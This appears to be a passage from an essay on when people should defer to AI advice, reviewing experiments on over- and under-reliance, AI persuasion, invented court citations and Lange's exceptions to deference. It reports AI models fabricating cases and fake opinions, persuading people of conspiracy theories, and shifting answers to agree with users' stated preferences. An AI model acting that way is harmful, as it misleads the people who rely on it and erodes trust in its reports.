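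### What people lose by overruling a better source

The calculation favours the person in one respect. It assumes that they are as accurate on unfamiliar questions as on familiar ones, but human judgement also gets worse outside its experience. If the person's accuracy on unfamiliar questions is 50 per cent, the machine is right in 60 per cent of disagreements about them, and the person should defer on both kinds of question. The strongest argument for deference is that even a machine with poor accuracy can be more accurate than the person.

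Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, measured what people lose by not deferring. They gave 192 people four questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine, and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The participants first answered alone, then questioned GPT-3.5, an old model, for as long as they liked. They knew the model was usually but not always right. The researchers had chosen the questions so that the model's first answer was right on exactly three of each person's four.

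People alone were right about 55 per cent of the time. After consulting the model they were right 71 per cent of the time, but copying the model's first answer would have got them 75 per cent. They correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions that the model had first got wrong. The 71 per cent figure implies that they also wrongly answered about 100 of the 576 it had first got right.

*Over-reliance* means accepting a source's wrong answers, and *under-reliance* means rejecting its right ones. These participants did a lot of both. They could partly tell good answers from bad, since they moved less towards the model's answer when it was wrong. In 40 of the 72 successes, they had noticed the model contradicting itself or had worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways. In another 20, the model had simply given the right answer this time. Showing people arguments for both answers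 beforehand made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but did not clearly improve their accuracy overall.

The participants were amateurs in difficult subjects, and an experienced lawyer would presumably have done better on the legal questions. However, Recchia and colleagues also describe a review by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) of 106 experiments, which had a similar result. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the people, but it usually beat both when the people were better. The most recent studies, from 2022 and 2023, did not show the overall loss, so it may depend on the tools or the tasks.

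Human help should be most valuable in cases unlike those the AI was trained on. In 2021 Liu and colleagues tested this on three difficult tasks, and the human–AI teams still did no better than the AI alone.

People and a model sometimes do better together than either does alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues in which this happened. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Much of the success may have come from a simple rule of answering the questions they knew themselves and copying the model's answers to the rest. This rule works only while people know things that the model doesn't, so its benefit shrinks as models improve.

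### Why a convincing answer is weak evidence

How much a user can learn from a convincing case for an answer depends on how much more often true answers sound convincing than false ones. Suppose yes and no are equally likely at first, and a human adviser makes a convincing case for 90 per cent of true answers and 30 per cent of false ones. A user who hears a convincing case should then be 75 per cent sure of the answer. If a more skilful adviser makes one for 95 per cent of true answers and 90 per cent of false ones, the user should be only 51 per cent sure.

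AI systems are now very skilful at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on 18,978 written conversations in which an AI or a person tried to change somebody's mind. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the political issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The AI systems still shifted opinions by 4.6 points more on a 100-point scale. In a separate test, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

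The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write quickly. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had since been coached. A user could ask for short answers, but an adviser as persuasive as a coached debating champion can still convince people of a false claim.

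The experiments measured opinions on policy and willingness to give, not how often AI persuades people of falsehoods. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier studies in which chatbots talked people into conspiracy theories as well as out of them. Looking things up doesn't always protect people either. In the second study by Recchia and colleagues, participants researched a model's answers online and became more confident in them even when the answers were wrong.

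### Invented cases in court

Some lawyers have cited cases invented by AI in their court filings, although they are trained to check their sources and anyone can find out in seconds whether a case exists. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on such material. It listed 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most of the decisions involve people without a lawyer, but over 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026).

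In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court and the opposing lawyers questioned the decisions, the two lawyers stood by them and submitted what they said were copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also made up. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) describes a lawyer who put his brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. Of the 60 cases he cited, 14 did not exist. After further false citations in later filings, the judge entered a default judgment against his client. Judges have made the same mistake. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a US appeals court took a case away from a judge whose order contained a non-existent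 decision and statements from fictitious people.

These cases show that over-reliance happens even when checking is easy and a mistake can end a career, but not how common it is. The database can't include fabrications that no court noticed, and nobody knows how many filings used AI without trouble. Charlotin told Robert that he didn't think there were "that many cases, all things considered". There is no comparable list of lawyers who ignored a correct answer from an AI and lost, so the public record makes over-reliance look like the only danger.

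The problem extends beyond courts to scientific papers. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) examined 111 million references in such papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 of those from 2025 alone were hallucinated.

Invented cases may be getting rarer. Charlotin's count fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 376 in the third, though he may still find more cases from recent months. He attributes the drop largely to better AI. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* describes an analysis, not yet peer-reviewed, that repeated old tests on 20 models. The newest models almost never invented a source, but recent models endorsed users' preferences more often than earlier ones had.

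Better models could leave lawyers with errors that are harder to catch. Hicks points out that a database search exposes a fake case, but only a careful reader will notice that a real case doesn't support the argument. It takes a lawyer who knows the client to recognise that a brief has conceded a point unnecessarily. A user who checks the citations and finds them all genuine may trust the rest of the brief more than it deserves.

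### When to withhold deference

Lange proposes that people defer by default to an AI with a well-established advantage, and lists four reasons to hold back:

- the question lies outside the domain in which somebody has validated the AI;
- there is evidence that the AI is biased or keeps making the same error;
- a comparably reliable person or AI disagrees;
- the user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider.

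He presents this as a total evidence view, but in practice it is close to preemption with exceptions, since a user who finds none of the four defers. That may be an advantage, because the experiments suggest that people are poor at weighing a model's answer case by case, and a default with a few definite exceptions is easier for them to apply.

The first exception corresponds to the unfamiliar questions in the calculation and is much easier to apply to a narrow system. A hospital can list which scanners and patients a tumour detector was tested on, but there is no such list for a general chatbot, which will answer questions about anything. Lange expects few current systems to meet his conditions for authority, but names medical imaging among the fields that come close. Where nobody can check any answers, the first exception always applies, unless a plan like Shulman's can show that good reasoning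 carries over from checkable questions.

The third exception works best when the other source doesn't share the AI's errors, but a second model often shares them. For the fourth, Lange suggests giving the AI the missing information and asking again. This is sensible if the information is a fact, such as the change of washing powder. If the user reveals which answer they prefer, though, the AI may change its answer just to agree with them.

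All four exceptions depend on the user still knowing enough to notice them. A radiologist who accepts every reading for five years may lose the skill to spot a bad one. Suppose that her accuracy on unfamiliar scans falls from 80 to 60 per cent, and that the machine's is also 60. When they disagree, she is then only as likely to be right as the machine, so she has no reason to overrule it. People who look for exceptions and almost never find one tend to stop looking, so making deference conditional may not keep experts engaged, as Lange hopes it will. It would probably help more if the radiologist read some scans before seeing the machine's answer and later compared both readings with the biopsy results. This would keep up her skill and show how often she and the machine are each right on each kind of scan.
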